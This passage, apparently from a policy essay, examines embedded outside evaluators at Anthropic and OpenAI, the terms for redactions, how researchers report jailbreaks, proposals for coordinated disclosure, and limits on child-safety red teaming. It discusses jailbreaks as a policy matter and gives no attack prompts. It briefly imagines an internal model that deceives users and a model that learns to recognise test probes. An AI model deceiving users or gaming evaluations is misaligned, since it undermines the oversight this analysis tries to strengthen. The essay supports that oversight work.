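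Independent checkers can also examine the withheld material without publishing it, though they may need to see a lot of it. Suppose a company reports 3 successes in 1,000 attempts, and a checker regrades a random 60 of the 997 failures. If all 60 were failures, the checker can be 95% confident only that the judge missed at most 47 successes, so the true number could be as high as 50. If the checker regraded 300 and all were failures, the limit would fall to 8 missed successes. When the published rate is this low, the checker should ideally see everything.

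### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and see material that the public can't. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. The evaluators have had to negotiate terms with each company.

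Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then cited two unnamed people who said that in those negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another person told Reuters that arguments over redactions arise because information companies want to protect can also be needed to judge a model's risk.

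Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, two days after that story. Six METR employees now have access similar to a staff member's, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

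OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each study a different part of OpenAI's safety work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo and Transluce have publicly described their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
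|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

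Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. This right gives OpenAI a reason to use redactions sparingly, since a public complaint from Apollo could do more damage than the finding.

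Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and workspace. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved each request. If the two disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings.

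The most serious restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of these but can't publish any results about it. If it found that such a model often deceived its users, the board committee would find out but the public wouldn't. Transluce can tell readers when an ordinary redaction has removed something that mattered. With this restriction, readers know it exists but can't tell whether it is hiding a problem.

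Apollo also may publish something an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. There is a fair reason for the rule, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony against it.

Critics have focused on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can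 ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but considers Altman's promise unmet.

Goodfire's work is the least useful to outsiders. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

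On paper, METR has stronger rights at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI. METR has already published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development, which NPR says caused concern in the field. That is decent evidence that METR can publish alarming findings, but a finding that threatens a model's release will be a harder test of the arrangement.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

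Most people who discover a jailbreak have no agreement with the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they also have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received only an automated reply to the SpaceXAI report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He has personal contacts at these companies, but the companies still dispute how serious his findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

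As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific programs for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounty programs that paid for successful jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading on criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. It was unclear whether researchers could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

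Anthropic has very different rules for cyberattacks. Its program for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference. That is plausible, but safety is also a reason for stricter rules on weapons, because instructions for making a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret forever, but not the fact that someone found a jailbreak.

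Researchers also risk punishment for testing at all, since trying to get harmful answers usually violates a company's terms of use. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers flaws in general-purpose AI systems more broadly, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for testers. They also proposed that developers run disclosure programs with a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Because many flaws carry over from one developer's model to another's, they wanted a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

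Barton-Cooper and Gleave take their model from cybersecurity. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws, told the affected companies, and published advisories after giving them time to release a fix. Researchers traditionally agreed to stay silent for a few months, but no single company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

They ask developers to make four changes now:

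- limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, so researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other developers at any time
- publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with an independent appeal
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share jailbreak data and defences with each other regularly

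Later, an independent clearing house would receive the reports, grade them by the same criteria and notify every affected developer at once. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Those figures would be more useful than most of what developers now publish about jailbreaks after release. A popular model would attract more testers and therefore more reports, so the figures would still need careful reading.

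In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. It depends on developers choosing to take part, and they may have a legal reason not to, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence.

### When a jailbreak has no patch

A software flaw is often a specific mistake in the code, and correcting it stops the attack on every machine that installs the update. A jailbreak exploits behaviour the model learned in training, and a developer can block one wording but leave many paraphrases that still work. A filter broad enough to catch them all may also block legitimate questions. Google rejects disclosure programs for jailbreaks partly on these grounds, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies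 instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee that Google would respond.

They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red partly supports this, as it cut the success rate of one class of attack from over 95% to below 10%. But if each attempt still had an independent 9% chance of success, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. That is a large improvement, but people who fix a software flaw normally expect the old attack to stop working.

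The proposal allows for imperfect fixes. The period of silence would end after a set time even if the developer hadn't finished, and the full prompts would stay confidential afterwards. Google's objection is therefore a good reason to keep prompts confidential, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, but a poor reason to refuse reports. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Even then, a report could lead the developer to train its next model differently.

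### Child safety

The law can restrict red teaming itself as well as publication. The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works on child sexual exploitation and abuse, describes these restrictions in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). In most other areas, testers can try to produce the harmful material, keep it as evidence and show it to a checker in confidence. Here, the law limits what they may generate or possess, so they often have to test with lawful content and scenarios that resemble the real danger.

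A zero result on such substitutes is weaker evidence than it may seem from the number of probes. A model might refuse every lawful substitute and still fail on an illegal request, and adding more substitutes wouldn't reveal that failure. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that the law limits what testing can uncover. It asks policymakers to help create laws that permit clearly defined safety tests, and recommends involving child safety and legal specialists in deciding what to test directly and what to test through substitutes.

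If a test produces illegal material by accident, the company must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The coalition has created a standard template for reports of AI-generated material, including material from red teaming, so that NCMEC and the police know when the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. Companies should also list these reports separately in their public figures, because otherwise a company that tests more would appear to have more abuse on its service.

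The Tech Coalition also warns that finding more harmful outputs may mean that a company has improved its testing. Its members would benefit if readers worried less about high numbers, but the point is sound. In its example, 500 harmful outputs is a rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. Even a rate can mislead if the attacks have become harder. Suppose a company finds 20 failures in 1,000 probes one year. The next year it finds 10 failures in the same probes and 60 in 1,000 new, harder ones. Its failure rate has risen from 2% to 3.5%, although the model failed half as often on the original probes.

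A company can make this clear without publishing any probes by reporting results for the old and new ones separately. It should also say whether it used the old probes in training. If it did, the fall from 20 failures to 10 may only mean that the model has learned to recognise the test.
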